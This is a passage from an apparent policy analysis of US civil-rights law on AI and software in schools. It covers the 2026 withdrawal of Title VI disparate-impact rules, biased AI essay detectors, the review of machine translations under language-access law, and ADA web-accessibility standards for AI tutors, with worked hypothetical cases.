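The Department's strongest argument is legal. In Sandoval, the Supreme Court called it "beyond dispute" that Title VI itself bans only intentional discrimination, and it assumed without deciding that the disparate-impact regulations were valid. The Department concludes that an agency should not use regulations to forbid what the statute permits. Opponents can answer that Congress told agencies to write rules to carry out Title VI, and that the first rules, issued the same year Congress passed the Act, already covered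 effects. A rule against unjustified effects can also catch intentional bias that nobody could prove. The Supreme Court has never decided whether the regulations are valid, and the current Court could well side with the Department.

The U.S. Department of Education also argues that the old rules forced schools into racial balancing. It said in its announcement that disparate-impact provisions let "demographic data alone" establish a violation. That is an overstatement, because a school could still justify its policy. Catherine Lhamon, who led OCR under Presidents Obama and Biden, told Walsh and Sawchuk that the office sometimes found no unjustified impact. The concern is still partly valid, since an investigation is expensive and a district might prefer to adjust its numbers before one begins. Sabin Sidney, a Department spokesperson, made this argument about school discipline, saying that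 earlier administrations had coerced schools into disciplining pupils differently by race (Ma, 2026, *Trump administration moves to limit fixes for systemic racism in schools*).

The argument is weaker for a detector than for discipline. People disagree about how much bias contributes when one group of pupils gets more suspensions. One interviewee told Langreo that poverty and family dynamics also play a role. But if every essay in a test is honest, pupils' behaviour cannot explain why the detector flags one group ten times as often. A school can also reduce the gap without a quota by requiring better evidence before it accuses any pupil.

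### The objections and the prospect of lawsuits

Sixty civil rights and education organisations condemned the rule on the day the Department announced it. They included the NAACP's Legal Defense Fund, the American Federation of Teachers and a group of former OCR staff. In the National Center for Youth Law's *Civil Rights Groups Condemn Department of Education Final Rule* (2026), they said the rule had "no basis in law or morality" and called the lack of public comment "indefensible". They wanted the Department to reinstate and enforce the provisions. Their examples were school closures and discipline, not AI.

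"No basis in law" goes too far, given what the Supreme Court said in Sandoval. Ray Li of the Legal Defense Fund, who used to work at OCR, makes a more persuasive objection. He told Walsh and Sawchuk that the regulations influenced districts even when OCR wasn't enforcing them, because administrators wrote policies with disparate impact in mind.

Software makes that influence more important, because no single teacher can see the pattern. If the 1,000 essays come from 40 classes, the 38 false flags average about one per class. English learners receive more than half of these flags, but only someone who adds up the whole school's figures by language group will notice. The old regulations gave districts a legal reason to add up the figures this way.

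Nixon Peabody expected lawsuits and warned institutions in late July not to assume that the new position was settled. Challengers could ask a court to suspend the rule because the Department skipped public comment or failed to justify reversing decades of practice. In a similar dispute about lending, fair housing groups sued the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in May over changes to its disparate-impact rules, according to ABC News.

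Even a complete victory would help the mother little in the short term. It would restore the old regulations, but under *Sandoval* she still could not sue to enforce them, and OCR would still answer to an administration that opposes them.

### The withdrawal of the AI document

The Department rescinded 118 documents on 3 December 2026, including the AI document, as Klein reported. The oldest dated from 1979. Education Secretary Linda McMahon wrote that the Department would no longer rely on them as statements of its "current interpretation, policy, or enforcement position", according to Knott (2026), in *ED Rescinds ‘Outdated’ Guidance Docs*. The Department was acting on a January 2025 executive order that required agencies to scrap ten rules or guidance documents for each new one.

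The document had probably fallen out of use much earlier. A personal blog post, *How AI violates civil rights* (2025), complained that August that the administration had sent it "down the memory hole" and linked to a copy saved elsewhere. A copy from April 2026 already carried a notice that the Department had formally rescinded the document. December's announcement may therefore have confirmed an earlier decision.

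The Department's general reason was that the 118 documents were "outdated, inconsistent, or unnecessary" and that removing them would curb "federal micromanagement", Modan reported. The AI document was outdated in places. It referred readers to the Department's 2015 letter on English learners, which the Department had withdrawn as "not aligned with Administration priorities" (Chalkbeat's *Trump administration rolls back pivotal guidance about educational rights of English learners* (2025)). It also took part of its definition of AI from an executive order that President Trump had revoked.

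It is harder to call the document inconsistent with the July rule, because OCR had not relied on disparate impact. Whether it was unnecessary depends on how well districts understand the law without it. Superintendents who don't know that a bad translation can violate Title VI lose a free, readable explanation. The charge of micromanagement fits poorly, since OCR had set no limits on error rates and required no tests.

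The July rule was the more serious change for pupils because it removed a legal ground for complaints. The guidance withdrawn in December explained such grounds, most of which still exist.

### The duties that remain

Schools must still obey Title VI itself. The July rule also leaves in place their obligations to end a hostile environment and prevent harassment from recurring, according to the New Jersey School Boards Association's notice *U.S. Department of Education Rescinds Title VI Regulations*. Parents can still sue over intentional discrimination. The Equal Educational Opportunities Act of 1974 separately allows lawsuits over language barriers.

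Districts must also keep compliance data and give it to the Department on request. Nixon Peabody notes that these data can be a school's best evidence that it applied neutral criteria consistently. It is therefore still in a district's own interest to record which students its detector flags.

State law is now the main protection against unequal results. Nixon Peabody lists California, New York, Illinois, Massachusetts and Rhode Island among the states where duties to avoid such results may continue. In California, Government Code section 11135 bars discrimination by recipients of state funding. Public Advocates' *U.S. Department of Education Guts Civil Rights Protections for Students* (2026) calls on the state to go further and supports private enforcement in state courts. The mother's complaint could therefore succeed in Sacramento but fail in a state with no such law, even if both schools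 used the same detector with the same error rates.

The US Constitution gives her son some protection whatever his national origin. In Goss v. Lopez (1975), the Supreme Court held that, except in emergencies, a public school must tell a pupil what the evidence is and let him respond before suspending him. A school that suspends a pupil based on a percentage it cannot explain may have trouble meeting that standard. The ruling offers much less protection against a failing grade, which courts usually leave to teachers.

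### OCR's capacity

OCR needs staff to investigate complaints, and it received almost 23,000 in the 2024 fiscal year, a record at the time. In March 2025 the Department laid off a large part of OCR's staff and closed seven of its twelve regional offices. ABC News reports that advocates now believe the office's downsizing and transfer weaken protection for students of color, as does its priority for cases that treat racial equity policies as discrimination against white students.

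The transfer does not change what Title VI forbids, but an investigation can stall when the staff who know the case leave. Delay matters a great deal in AI detector cases. A student who fails an essay in November may need a corrected transcript for college applications in January, so a finding two years later would be of little use.

The mother should probably start with the school's own appeal process and her state's education agency, and also file with OCR. OCR no longer pursues unequal results alone, so a table of error rates would not be enough to support her complaint. She would do better to find out whether the principal accepted a fluent classmate's denial that term but rejected her son's.

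## Language access and machine translation in US schools

A Title VI complaint about unequal results now needs evidence of intent, but a family can win under two other federal laws without proving that anyone meant to discriminate. The Equal Educational Opportunities Act of 1974 protects English learners. The Individuals with Disabilities Education Act (IDEA) gives parents of pupils in special education a right to interpreters and to notices in their own language.

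Congress first passed both laws in the 1970s, long before schools had usable translation software, so neither sets rules for machine translation. The clearest federal statement on that subject was a footnote in a Dear Colleague letter from the U.S. Department of Justice and U.S. Department of Education (2015).

### Lau v. Nichols and the 1974 Act

In the early 1970s, about 1,800 pupils of Chinese ancestry in San Francisco spoke little English and got no extra help with it. The city argued that it gave them the same teachers, books and lessons as everyone else. In Lau v. Nichols (1974) the Supreme Court ruled against the city under Title VI, because pupils who don't understand the language of the classroom gain little from identical treatment. The justices did not choose a remedy, so San Francisco could teach the pupils English, teach them in Chinese or try something else.

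The Department of Justice's *Implementation of Executive Order No. 14,224* (July 2025), a memo by Attorney General Pamela Bondi, goes too far in describing Lau as "since overruled." In Sandoval, the 2001 case about Alabama's English-only driving test, the Court rejected Lau's view that Title VI itself bans unintended effects, but it did not hold that schools may leave pupils without help. In Horne v. Flores (2009), the Court wrote that "of course" Arizona had to act on its pupils' language barriers.

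But they were applying the 1974 Act, so Bondi has a point about Title VI. Since the July 2026 rule, OCR has had little to enforce under Lau against a district that unintentionally neglects English learners.

The Equal Educational Opportunities Act became law seven months after Lau. Under it, a state denies equal opportunity if a school agency fails to take "appropriate action to overcome language barriers" that keep pupils from taking part equally in lessons. A federal appeals court held in 1981 that a failure to act can violate this provision whether or not the school meant to discriminate. A district could read the provision's words "on account of" national origin as a reference to motive, but another part of the same section bans "deliberate" segregation, so Congress knew how to require intent when it wanted to.

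OCR does not enforce the Act, so a family has to sue or persuade the Justice Department to sue. The Act covers barriers to pupils' participation in lessons, so it is an awkward basis for a complaint about a letter to parents. In Horne, the Court said that the Act requires appropriate action, not equal test results.

### The Castañeda test

The 1981 case was Castañeda v. Pickard, about a school district in Raymondville, Texas. The court wrote a three-part test for "appropriate action", and the two departments later used it under Title VI as well:

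1. Do at least some experts consider the teaching theory sound, or is it a legitimate experiment?
2. Are the school's programme and practices reasonably calculated to put that theory into effect?
3. After a fair trial, do the results show that pupils are overcoming their language barriers within a reasonable time?

If a district replaced half of its English lessons for beginners with an AI tutor, it could probably meet the first part, which is a low bar, by finding an expert who supports the idea. The second part depends on practical matters such as working devices and trained teachers. The school in OCR's 2024 example, which relied on software to teach English and had no trained teacher, would probably fail the second part.

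The third part takes longest because the departments expected districts to follow pupils for years and to compare current English learners, former ones and pupils who never needed help. If 60 of 100 beginners used to reach proficiency within five years, and only 45 do so with the tutor, the district has a good reason to change its approach. But by then the vendor will have replaced the underlying model several times, so the data will describe a product that no longer exists. A district that wants to know sooner has to test the tutor directly.

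Castañeda doesn't set an accuracy standard either. A tutor whose explanations in Spanish were wrong 10% of the time could pass if the programme as a whole worked.

### What schools owe parents

The 2015 letter counted parents as limited English proficient (LEP) if they had limited English in any one of speaking, listening, reading or writing. Under the letter, schools had to give these parents the information that other parents get, in a language they could understand. The U.S. Departments of Justice and Education listed report cards, permission forms, discipline procedures and anything about special education as examples of essential information.

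Districts also had to find out which parents needed help, for instance through a question on the enrolment form. They were to accept what parents said about needing help, and to remember that a child who speaks perfect English may have a parent who doesn't. Interpreters and translators had to know the specialised terms in both languages and have training in ethics and confidentiality, so being bilingual did not by itself qualify a staff member to interpret. The failures that federal investigators had found included schools using pupils, siblings or friends to interpret for parents.

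IDEA's requirements are narrower but firmer, because they are in binding regulations. A school must do whatever is necessary to ensure that a parent understands a special education meeting, including arranging an interpreter. Before it changes or refuses a service, it must send a written notice explaining the decision and the reasons for it. The notice must be in the parent's native language unless that is clearly not feasible. If the language has no written form, the school must have the notice translated aloud and check that the parent understands it. The regulations do not expressly require a written translation of the pupil's whole education programme, which can run to dozens of pages.

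| Law | Whom it protects on language | Must a family prove intent? | Who can act on a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Title VI | English learners and LEP parents | Yes, in the government's present view | OCR, the Justice Department, private lawsuits |
| Equal Educational Opportunities Act | English learners | No | The Justice Department, private lawsuits |
| IDEA | LEP parents of pupils with disabilities | No | State education agencies, hearing officers, then courts |

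### Footnote 103

The departments addressed machine translation in footnote 103 of the letter. They wrote that some districts were using web-based tools, which was appropriate only if the translation accurately conveyed the meaning of the original, including its technical vocabulary. An inaccurate translation was inconsistent with a district's duty to communicate with LEP parents. To ensure essential information was accurate, a district would therefore need to have the machine translation "reviewed, and edited as needed, by an individual qualified to do so".

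In the footnote, the departments also reminded districts that the Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act applies when a teacher pastes a pupil's evaluation into a free website. The company may store the text, so the teacher may lose control of it. The Act is a statute, so it still binds schools regardless of the letter.

This short footnote answered the five questions unusually well. It applied to districts, set out what they had to do and gave a measure, which was whether the translation kept the original meaning. A qualified person was to check each document before it went out, and OCR or the Justice Department could investigate if a parent complained. The footnote set no acceptable error rate, so it was not a full accuracy standard. It still came much closer to one than the 2026 grant priority or UNESCO's guidance, because it required a human check for a particular kind of document.

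The letter had less legal force than its wording suggested, because the departments stated in another footnote that it "does not add requirements to applicable law". A district could have argued that the law required accurate communication but let districts decide how to achieve it, and that mandatory review was therefore a new duty. A similar objection defeated the 2025 letter on diversity programmes. The departments would probably have answered that a school where no one reads Vietnamese can't know whether its Vietnamese notice is correct without a review.

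### Translation errors by language

Most of the useful measurements of machine translation accuracy come from hospitals, not schools. Discharge instructions are a fair comparison for school messages because they are short and practical, contain some technical terms and go home with families who may not be able to check them. *Assessing the Use of Google Translate for Spanish and Chinese Translations* (Khoong et al., 2019) tested 647 sentences from such instructions. Google Translate translated 92% of them accurately into Spanish and 81% into Chinese. Errors that could have caused significant harm affected 2% of the Spanish sentences and 8% of the Chinese ones.

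Those rates sound tolerable until one considers a whole letter:

| Language | Accurate sentences | Potentially harmful sentences | Chance of at least one harmful sentence in a 20-sentence letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 92% | 2% | 33% |
| Chinese | 81% | 8% | 81% |

The last column assumes that errors are independent. In practice they probably cluster in difficult letters, so the true figures would be lower.

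Google Translate was less accurate in other languages than in Spanish. In *A Pragmatic Assessment of Google Translate* (2021), Taira and colleagues tested emergency department instructions in seven languages and found that the software kept the meaning 94% of the time in Spanish but only 55% in Armenian. One Armenian translation changed advice to take ibuprofen for pain into advice to take an anti-tank missile. A parent would notice that mistake but would miss a dropped "not".

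Translation software has improved a lot since then, so these numbers are poor estimates of what a district would get today. The gap between languages is more likely to persist. Brewster and colleagues (2024) compared ChatGPT and Google Translate with professional translators on instructions for children's care. Both tools came close to the professionals in Spanish and Portuguese but did worse in Haitian Creole, which has much less text online.

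A district could use the review in footnote 103 to find its own error rates. The reviewer would only have to record the language and each correction that changed the meaning. If 500 Spanish notices in a row needed no such correction, the true rate would probably be below about 0.6%, and the district could reasonably start checking only a sample of Spanish notices. Those results would give it no basis for checking only a sample of Armenian ones. The footnote made no allowance for software shown to be accurate in this way, which was a weakness, although few tools would have qualified in 2015.

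### English as the official language

On 1 March 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14224, which made English the official language of the United States. It revoked Executive Order 13166, the 2000 order under which federal agencies planned language services for the public and wrote guidance for the bodies they fund. But the new order stated that nothing in it "requires or directs any change in the services provided by any agency", according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *EO 14224 "Designating English as the Official Language of the United States"*.

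The order affects federal agencies more directly than schools. Agencies' duties to provide language services came largely from the earlier order that the President revoked, and the Congressional Research Service's *Overview of Language-Access Requirements for Federally Funded Programs and Federal Agencies* concludes that those duties are now in doubt. School districts' duties come from statutes, which a President can't revoke.

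The guidance explaining those duties was easier to remove. In April 2025 the Justice Department withdrew its 2002 guidance for the organisations it funds. Under that guidance, the organisations had weighed four factors: how many people with limited English proficiency they served, how often they served them, how important the service was and what resources they had. The Department of Homeland Security's *DHS Notice of Rescission of 2011 Limited English Proficiency Guidance* (2026) withdrew the equivalent guidance for that department's funding recipients in July 2026, citing the order.

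Bondi's memo of 14 July 2025 told federal agencies how to carry out the order. She announced that her department would phase out "unnecessary multilingual offerings", and she encouraged other agencies to consider English-only services where the law allows. Under a heading about saving costs, she also encouraged agencies to consider "responsible use of artificial intelligence and machine translation" when they communicate with people with limited English proficiency (LEP). She did not define responsible use or mention human review.

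She did ask for accuracy in one place, saying that an agency that considers a multilingual service "mission critical" should translate the information accurately and note that the English version is authoritative. That note protects the agency more than the reader, because someone who needs the translation can't check it against the English and so bears the risk of any error. A school would gain little by adding such a note to an IDEA notice, because the regulations require the notice itself to be in the parent's language.

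Schools still have a reasonable case for using the software. A professional may need a week to translate a letter that a machine translates in seconds, and even an accurate invitation is useless if it arrives after the meeting. Some districts also can't find a qualified reviewer for each of the dozens of languages their families speak. The 2015 letter partly allowed for this by describing a district that, for less common languages, told parents about free interpreters who could explain documents aloud. A district could similarly send a machine translation marked as a draft right away and follow up with a phone call through an interpreter.

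The memo applies to federal agencies, not to the organisations they fund, as the National Health Law Program's *Language Access is Mission Critical… and Still the Law* stresses. *Federal Push for English-Only Services Worries Educators, Advocates* (Najarro, 2025) reports that experts on English learners saw no immediate effect on schools. But there is an indirect effect, because Bondi also directed other agencies, which investigate schools, to stop relying on disparate-impact regulations under Title VI.

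Her legal argument makes language cases in particular harder to prove. She wrote that speaking limited English is not the same as having a particular national origin. In her view, a language rule would count as disguised national-origin discrimination only if nothing else could explain it, and "such cases are rare". A district that sends out poor translations to save money could give cost as the explanation. The argument has support in the Eighth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Minnesota, Missouri and five other states. But the memo's footnotes cite decisions from other courts that treat language and national origin as closely linked, so judges elsewhere might not accept her argument. The memo does not mention the Equal Educational Opportunities Act.

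### The withdrawal of the 2015 letter

The Education Department withdrew the letter in August 2025 and added a red label marking it as available "for historical purposes only". Chalkbeat reported that neither department issued the usual public notice. The Education Department later called the letter "overly prescriptive" and said that states were best placed to decide how to educate their pupils, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project.

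That criticism is partly justified for a 40-page letter with detailed expectations about staffing, data and record-keeping. It is less justified for footnote 103, which let districts use any translation software and required a reviewer only for essential information.

Najarro reported that Julie Sugarman of the Migration Policy Institute, a think tank, expected fewer investigations. Sugarman said the Department had never been able to monitor every school and had relied on complaints, but no longer seemed interested in following them up. The duty itself has more support among educators than the policy might suggest. In a February 2025 survey, 63% of educators who had voted for President Trump supported the requirement to help pupils learn English, as did 87% of those who had voted for Kamala Harris.

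The two departments went further on 23 October 2026. In a joint notice (Federal Register document 2026-21685), they called seven documents issued between 2015 and 2023 "not enforceable" and said they would not rely on them when enforcing civil rights law, Modan reported. The documents covered English learners, racial harassment and college admissions, according to The EDU Ledger's *Justice, Education Departments Withdraw Seven Civil Rights Guidance Documents* (2026). The 2015 letter was evidently one of the seven. Its first page contains a sentence that a personal blog, janresseger, quotes from one of the cancelled documents in the post *Trump's Departments of Education and Justice Persist in Attacking Justice* (2026). The same post relays Modan's report that the Education Department closed its Office of English Language Acquisition in 2026.

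The departments reviewed the documents because a 2024 Supreme Court decision ended judicial deference to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. This is a weak reason for dropping the letter, since an agency may still explain how it understands the law even though courts can no longer treat its interpretation as decisive. The letter had never been enforceable by itself, so calling it "not enforceable" changed little. The promise not to rely on it matters more, because an OCR investigator can no longer cite footnote 103 when a district sends out an unchecked machine translation. The December withdrawal of 118 guidance documents followed six weeks later.

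### The federal health rule

Health care has a binding version of footnote 103. The Department of Health and Human Services issued it in 2024 under the Affordable Care Act, as part of regulation 45 CFR 92.201. It applies to health programmes that receive the department's money, including most hospitals. A qualified human translator must review a machine translation in any of these situations:

- The text is critical to a person's rights, benefits or meaningful access to the service.
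- Accuracy is essential.
- The original contains complex, technical or non-literal language.

A notice that ends a child's therapy would meet the first condition and probably all three. But the rule covers health programmes, so it could apply to a school's clinic and not to the special education office in the same school. Nothing about the risk to the family justifies this difference, which exists because one department issued a regulation and the other issued a letter.

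A regulation is also harder to drop than a letter, though EducationCounsel (2026) reported that the health department removed disparate-impact provisions from its Title VI regulations in July 2026 without public comment. Those provisions are in a different part of the federal code, so removing them did not by itself repeal the translation rule. A hospital should still check the rule's current text before relying on it, since the department has shown it is willing to rewrite its civil rights rules quickly.

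### One special education notice under the old and present positions

Suppose a district decides to end a nine-year-old's speech therapy on 1 February. His mother, Mrs Tran, reads Vietnamese but very little English. The English notice reads, "The team does not recommend continuing speech therapy." The district's translation software drops the "not" and nobody reviews the result, so Mrs Tran files the letter away, believing that the team recommends continuing the therapy.

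In mid-April Mrs Tran's son mentions that he hasn't seen the therapist since January. He has missed two half-hour sessions a week for about ten weeks, or ten hours of therapy. If Mrs Tran had understood the notice and requested a hearing before 1 February, IDEA's "stay-put" rule would usually have kept the therapy going until the dispute ended.

| Route | Before August 2025 | On 6 December 2026 |
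|---|---|---|
| Title VI complaint to OCR | Strong: special education notices were essential information and nobody reviewed this one | Weak without evidence of intent |
| Equal Educational Opportunities Act | Weak: the language barrier was hers, not her son's | Weak for the same reason |
| IDEA complaint or hearing | Strong | Strong |

Before August 2025, OCR could have compared the district's practice with the letter and probably negotiated an agreement to have a qualified person check future notices. Mrs Tran would not have had to show why the district skipped the review. OCR might have objected to the practice even if her notice had been correct.

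Today the district can answer that it used the software to save time, a reason unrelated to national origin. Mrs Tran would need more, such as proof that the district paid for human translators for French-speaking families but refused them for Vietnamese-speaking ones. Even then, the district might reply that it had a French translator on staff.

The parent still has a good case under IDEA. Although the district may argue that it sent a notice in Vietnamese, as the regulations require, the notice also had to describe the proposed change, and it described the opposite. A hearing officer can rule for a parent on a procedural error if it significantly impeded her opportunity to take part in decisions about her child's education, and this is a very clear example. The likely remedy is ten hours of make-up therapy.

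She can also complain to the state education agency within a year, and the agency normally has 60 days to decide. It can order the district to change its practice for other families. A state complaint may therefore work better than a lawsuit for a district-wide problem. When LEP parents sued the Philadelphia school district over untranslated special education documents, a federal appeals court ruled against them in 2021 because they had not first gone through IDEA's hearing process.

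The main difference for Mrs Tran is that she now has to prove more. Under the letter, the missing review was a failing in itself. Now she has to discover the mistranslation, since a parent who never learns that the notice was wrong will not complain. She then has to find someone who can explain the error to a hearing officer and show that it affected her decision.

Parents of children outside special education have lost more protection. If the same software omits a "not" when translating a suspension letter, IDEA doesn't apply and the 1974 Act is hard to apply. A parent who misses the hearing because of the error may have to rely on the pupil's constitutional right to notice before a suspension, or on whatever protection her state provides.

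## Disability access: a federal inclusion rule with a technical standard

Title II of the Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA), a 1990 civil rights law, bars state and local governments, including public schools and universities, from excluding people with disabilities from their services. The Department of Justice has taken the view since 1996 that this ban covers websites, but it did not specify how accessible they had to be until it issued *Nondiscrimination on the Basis of Disability* (2024). This regulation requires web pages and mobile apps to meet a published technical standard, so their accessibility can be tested.

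Schools don't have to meet the standard yet. In April 2026 the Department moved the deadlines to April 2027 for larger public bodies and April 2028 for smaller ones. The general ban on exclusion still applies.

### Whom the rule binds

The rule covers web content and apps that a public body provides "directly or through contractual, licensing, or other arrangements", so it applies to purchased software. The Department's fact sheet, *New Rule on the Accessibility of Web Content and Mobile Apps* (2024), gives the example of a city's parking app, which must meet the standard even if a private company runs it. An AI tutor that a district licenses for its pupils must also meet the standard.

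The duty falls on the district, not the vendor, so a blind pupil's family would sue the district. The district could recover its costs from the vendor only if the contract allowed it. *Web accessibility is becoming a buying requirement for US government software* (Nordqvist, 2026) therefore describes accessibility as a concern for suppliers long before launch. A free chatbot that one teacher tells her class to use is a harder case, because the district may have no arrangement with the company.

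The Department proposed in 2023 to exempt certain course content, but dropped the idea after public comments. That decision matters for AI tutors, since most of them sit behind a school login. Five exceptions remain. Applied to schools, they would probably work like this:

| Exception | Probably exempt | Probably not exempt |
|---|---|---|
| Archived content | A 2019 newsletter, unchanged, in an archive section | A newsletter written after the deadline |
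| Older documents | A PDF of a 2021 concert programme | A 2021 enrolment form that parents still use |
| Posts by outsiders | A parent's comment on a school message board | The message board itself |
| Secured documents about one person | A pupil's report card as a PDF | The same grades on a web page |
| Older social media posts | A 2022 post about a snow day | A post made after the deadline |

An exception removes only the duty to meet the technical standard, so a blind father could still ask the school for a report card he can read. A district also need not meet the standard to the extent that doing so would fundamentally alter a service or impose an undue financial and administrative burden. For a district to use either defence, its head or a deputy must consider all available resources and give written reasons.

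### Testing an AI tutor

The standard is the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG) 2.1, which the World Wide Web Consortium published in 2018. The guidelines have three levels: A, AA and AAA. A school needs level AA, which means meeting the 50 criteria in levels A and AA. The criteria apply to every step of a process, so an AI tutor fails if a pupil can't get through its sign-in page without a mouse, even if its lessons pass.

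Four of the requirements show what a tester would do:

| Requirement | Test | A failure |
|---|---|---|
| Screen-reader labels | Turn on a screen reader and listen to each control and image | The microphone icon comes out as "button" |
| Captions | Play each video without sound | A fractions video has no captions |
| Contrast | Measure text colour against background | Pale grey hints on white |
| Keyboard use | Put the mouse away and complete a lesson | A pupil can only answer by dragging tiles |

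The contrast ratio between two colours is (L1 + 0.05) / (L2 + 0.05), where L1 is the luminance of the lighter colour and L2 that of the darker, on a scale from 0 for black to 1 for white. Ordinary text needs a ratio of at least 4.5. If the tutor shows its hints on a white background in a grey with a luminance of 0.1845, the ratio is 1.05 / 0.2345, or 4.48, and the text fails. The next darker grey, with a luminance of 0.1812, gives 4.54 and passes, though hardly anyone could see the difference. The cut-off is somewhat arbitrary, but a vendor, a parent and a judge using the formula would all get the same answer.

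Other criteria need human judgement. Software can detect a missing image description but may miss a wrong one. *Title II Accessibility*, from the trade site Accessibility.com, therefore recommends combining automated scans with manual checks and screen-reader tests.

Generative AI is harder to test because it keeps producing new content after the test. A tutor might pass every test of its menus and stored lessons, yet include a new diagram with no description in 5% of its answers. A blind pupil who asks 40 questions a week would then meet about two such diagrams a week. A district would have to test a sample of the tutor's answers as well as its menus and stored lessons.

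### What a tutor could pass and still get wrong

Several WCAG criteria require one version of the content to be equivalent to another. For example, captions must match the speech, and an image description must serve the same purpose as the image. None of the 50 criteria requires the content to be accurate, so an AI tutor could tell a pupil that 7 × 8 is 54 and still meet the standard.

An app must also mark the language of its text in the code, so that a screen reader pronounces Spanish as Spanish, but the rule doesn't require the Spanish to make sense. The guidelines have a criterion on reading level, but only at level AAA, which the rule doesn't require.

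Speech recognition is a more serious gap in WCAG 2.1 for pupils with disabilities. A ten-year-old with cerebral palsy might answer aloud because typing tires him. If the app mishears 40% of his answers and 5% of his classmates', then on a 20-question quiz where every pupil knows every answer, it would mark about eight of his answers wrong and about one of each classmate's. The app could still meet the standard, because he could have used the keyboard and no criterion covers how accurately software recognizes speech.

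The older ADA regulations give him more protection. They require schools to communicate with people with disabilities as effectively as with others, and an app that misrecognizes his speech eight times as often probably doesn't meet that requirement. But the regulations set no maximum error rate, so his parents would have to argue that the app falls short.

### Section 504 and special education law

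Section 504 of the Rehabilitation Act of 1973 bans disability discrimination by any organization that takes federal money, including many private colleges. The Education Department's Section 504 regulations require public schools to identify pupils with disabilities and give them a free appropriate public education. A pupil who needs adjustments but no special teaching usually gets a written "504 plan".

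IDEA covers pupils who need special education, about 15% of those in public schools, and guarantees interpreters for parents. For each pupil, staff and parents write an individualised education programme (IEP) with goals and services, and they must consider whether the child needs assistive technology. In Endrew F. v. Douglas County School District (2017), the Supreme Court held that an IEP must aim at progress appropriate to the child's circumstances.

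An IEP can set an accuracy standard, which WCAG lacks. The boy's IEP could require a teacher to check every spoken answer that the app marks wrong. It could also bar the school from using his scores until the app recognises 95 of 100 sample answers correctly. That standard would be enforceable, but it would protect only one child.

His parents have several ways to enforce these duties:

| Law | What the school owes him | What his parents can do |
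|---|---|---|
| ADA Title II | Equally effective communication and, from 2027 or 2028, an app that meets WCAG 2.1 AA | Complain to OCR or the Justice Department within 180 days, or sue |
| Section 504 | Equal access and an appropriate education | Complain to OCR within 180 days, ask for a hearing, or sue |
| IDEA | An IEP that aims at appropriate progress | Complain to the state within a year, or request a hearing within two years and then go to court |

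If parents' real complaint is that the school denied their child an appropriate education, they usually have to go through an IDEA hearing before suing under the other two laws. The Supreme Court made an exception in 2023 for parents who want money damages, which IDEA doesn't provide. In most states, parents carry the burden of proof if they requested the hearing. A hearing can also be expensive. Parents who win can recover their lawyer's fees but not the cost of an expert witness.

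Intent matters less under disability law than it now does under Title VI. In June 2025 the Supreme Court unanimously rejected some lower courts' rule that pupils must prove bad faith or gross misjudgment by their school. The federal appeals court for the western states had already gone further in Payan v. Los Angeles Community College District (2021), a suit by two blind students over inaccessible course materials and software. It held that individuals can sue over a policy's unintended effects on people with disabilities. The appeals court for Ohio, Michigan, Kentucky and Tennessee has held that Section 504 does not cover such effects, so the boy would have a stronger case in Seattle than in Cleveland.

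### Complaints and settlements

Nobody routinely inspects school software for accessibility, so enforcement depends on complaints. More than a third of the complaints OCR received in fiscal year 2024 alleged disability discrimination.

A testable standard makes complaints much easier to prepare. Marcie Lipsitt, a special education advocate in Michigan, filed more than 2,000 complaints with OCR about the websites of schools and other education bodies, many of which then agreed to repair their pages. In March 2018 OCR gave itself the power to dismiss complaints from people who filed in bulk. It reversed that policy in November, after disability groups and the NAACP sued. A volunteer could hardly check that many districts for biased essay grading, which requires access to the software and a sample of pupils' work.

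The best-known settlements about education technology came before the 2024 rule:

| Institution | Technology | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Louisiana Tech University, 2013 | Online coursework that a blind student couldn't use for nearly a month | $23,543 in damages |
| Seattle Public Schools, 2015 | Website and maths software that a blind mother couldn't use | Repairs that the district expected to cost about $665,000 to $815,000 |
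| Miami University, Ohio, 2016 | Learning platforms and course materials | New purchasing rules and $25,000 for people with disabilities |
| University of California, Berkeley, 2022 | Free online courses, lectures and podcasts | A court-approved plan to make them accessible |

The repairs cost far more than the small payments to individuals. Seattle's estimate was roughly 0.1% of the district's annual budget at the time.

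After the Justice Department found in 2016 that many of Berkeley's free lectures lacked usable captions, the university removed more than 20,000 recordings from public view. The removal deprived other people of the lectures without helping deaf learners. A district could likewise satisfy the standard by withdrawing an AI tutor from all pupils because it doesn't work for a few, but it would do better to make the vendor fix the product.

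### The 2026 postponement

The Department of Justice's *Extension of Compliance Dates for Nondiscrimination on the Basis of Disability* (2026) postponed the deadline for large public bodies four days before they had to comply. It was an interim final rule, a type of regulation that takes effect before the public can comment.

| Population | Original deadline | Current deadline |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 or more | 24 April 2026 | 26 April 2027 |
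| Under 50,000, and special district governments | 26 April 2027 | 26 April 2028 |

The population figure counts residents, not pupils. The trade news site Higher Ed Dive describes it as the population of the surrounding city or county. For an independent school district, however, the rule uses the Census Bureau's estimate for the district itself, so a small district in a large county may have until 2028 to comply.

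The National Federation of the Blind, an advocacy organisation, sued on 21 May. Its complaint, *NFB v. DOJ* (2026), lists online course content among the services at stake. According to the lawyers Jenkins and Vu (2026), the Federation argues that the delay was arbitrary and that the Department had to take comments first. Accessibility.com reported that the case was still pending on 10 November and that the Federation had asked the judge to decide it without a trial.

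The Department said it skipped public comment because the April deadline left no time for it. That is not very convincing, because university associations had asked for a delay in May 2025. LFLegal's *Now There's a Lawsuit* (2026) recounts that the Department itself had signalled an ordinary proposal, with public comment, in September 2025. If the Federation wins and the court restores the original dates, large districts could already be out of compliance.

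The new dates may not be final either. The Department said it would consider proposing substantive changes to the rule during the extra year. According to *DOJ Delays Website Accessibility Compliance for 1 Year* (2026), from AASA, the school superintendents' association, such a proposal could change what the rule requires of K–12 schools.

### Cost and time

School associations told the Department that many districts lacked the money and staff to comply. One surveyed 60 of its members and found that many would probably have to hire people, would struggle to pay and feared lawsuits. Another worried that districts would rush into superficial compliance instead of making lasting improvements. Science and mathematics materials are particularly difficult because every equation and graph has to be readable by a screen reader. The Department said that generative AI could not yet reliably repair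 inaccessible content at scale.

Disability groups replied that complex learning technology can be accessible, especially if developers plan for accessibility from the start. They also pointed out that a delay penalises institutions that did the work on time, and that the undue-burden defence already protects districts that can't afford to comply. In a March letter quoted by LFLegal, the Federation wrote that public bodies had had "nearly thirty-six years to prepare".

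The Department answered that a district should not have to fight a lawsuit to prove it can't comply. This is fair, because a defence that requires a lawyer and a written finding is of little use to a district with 400 pupils and one technician.

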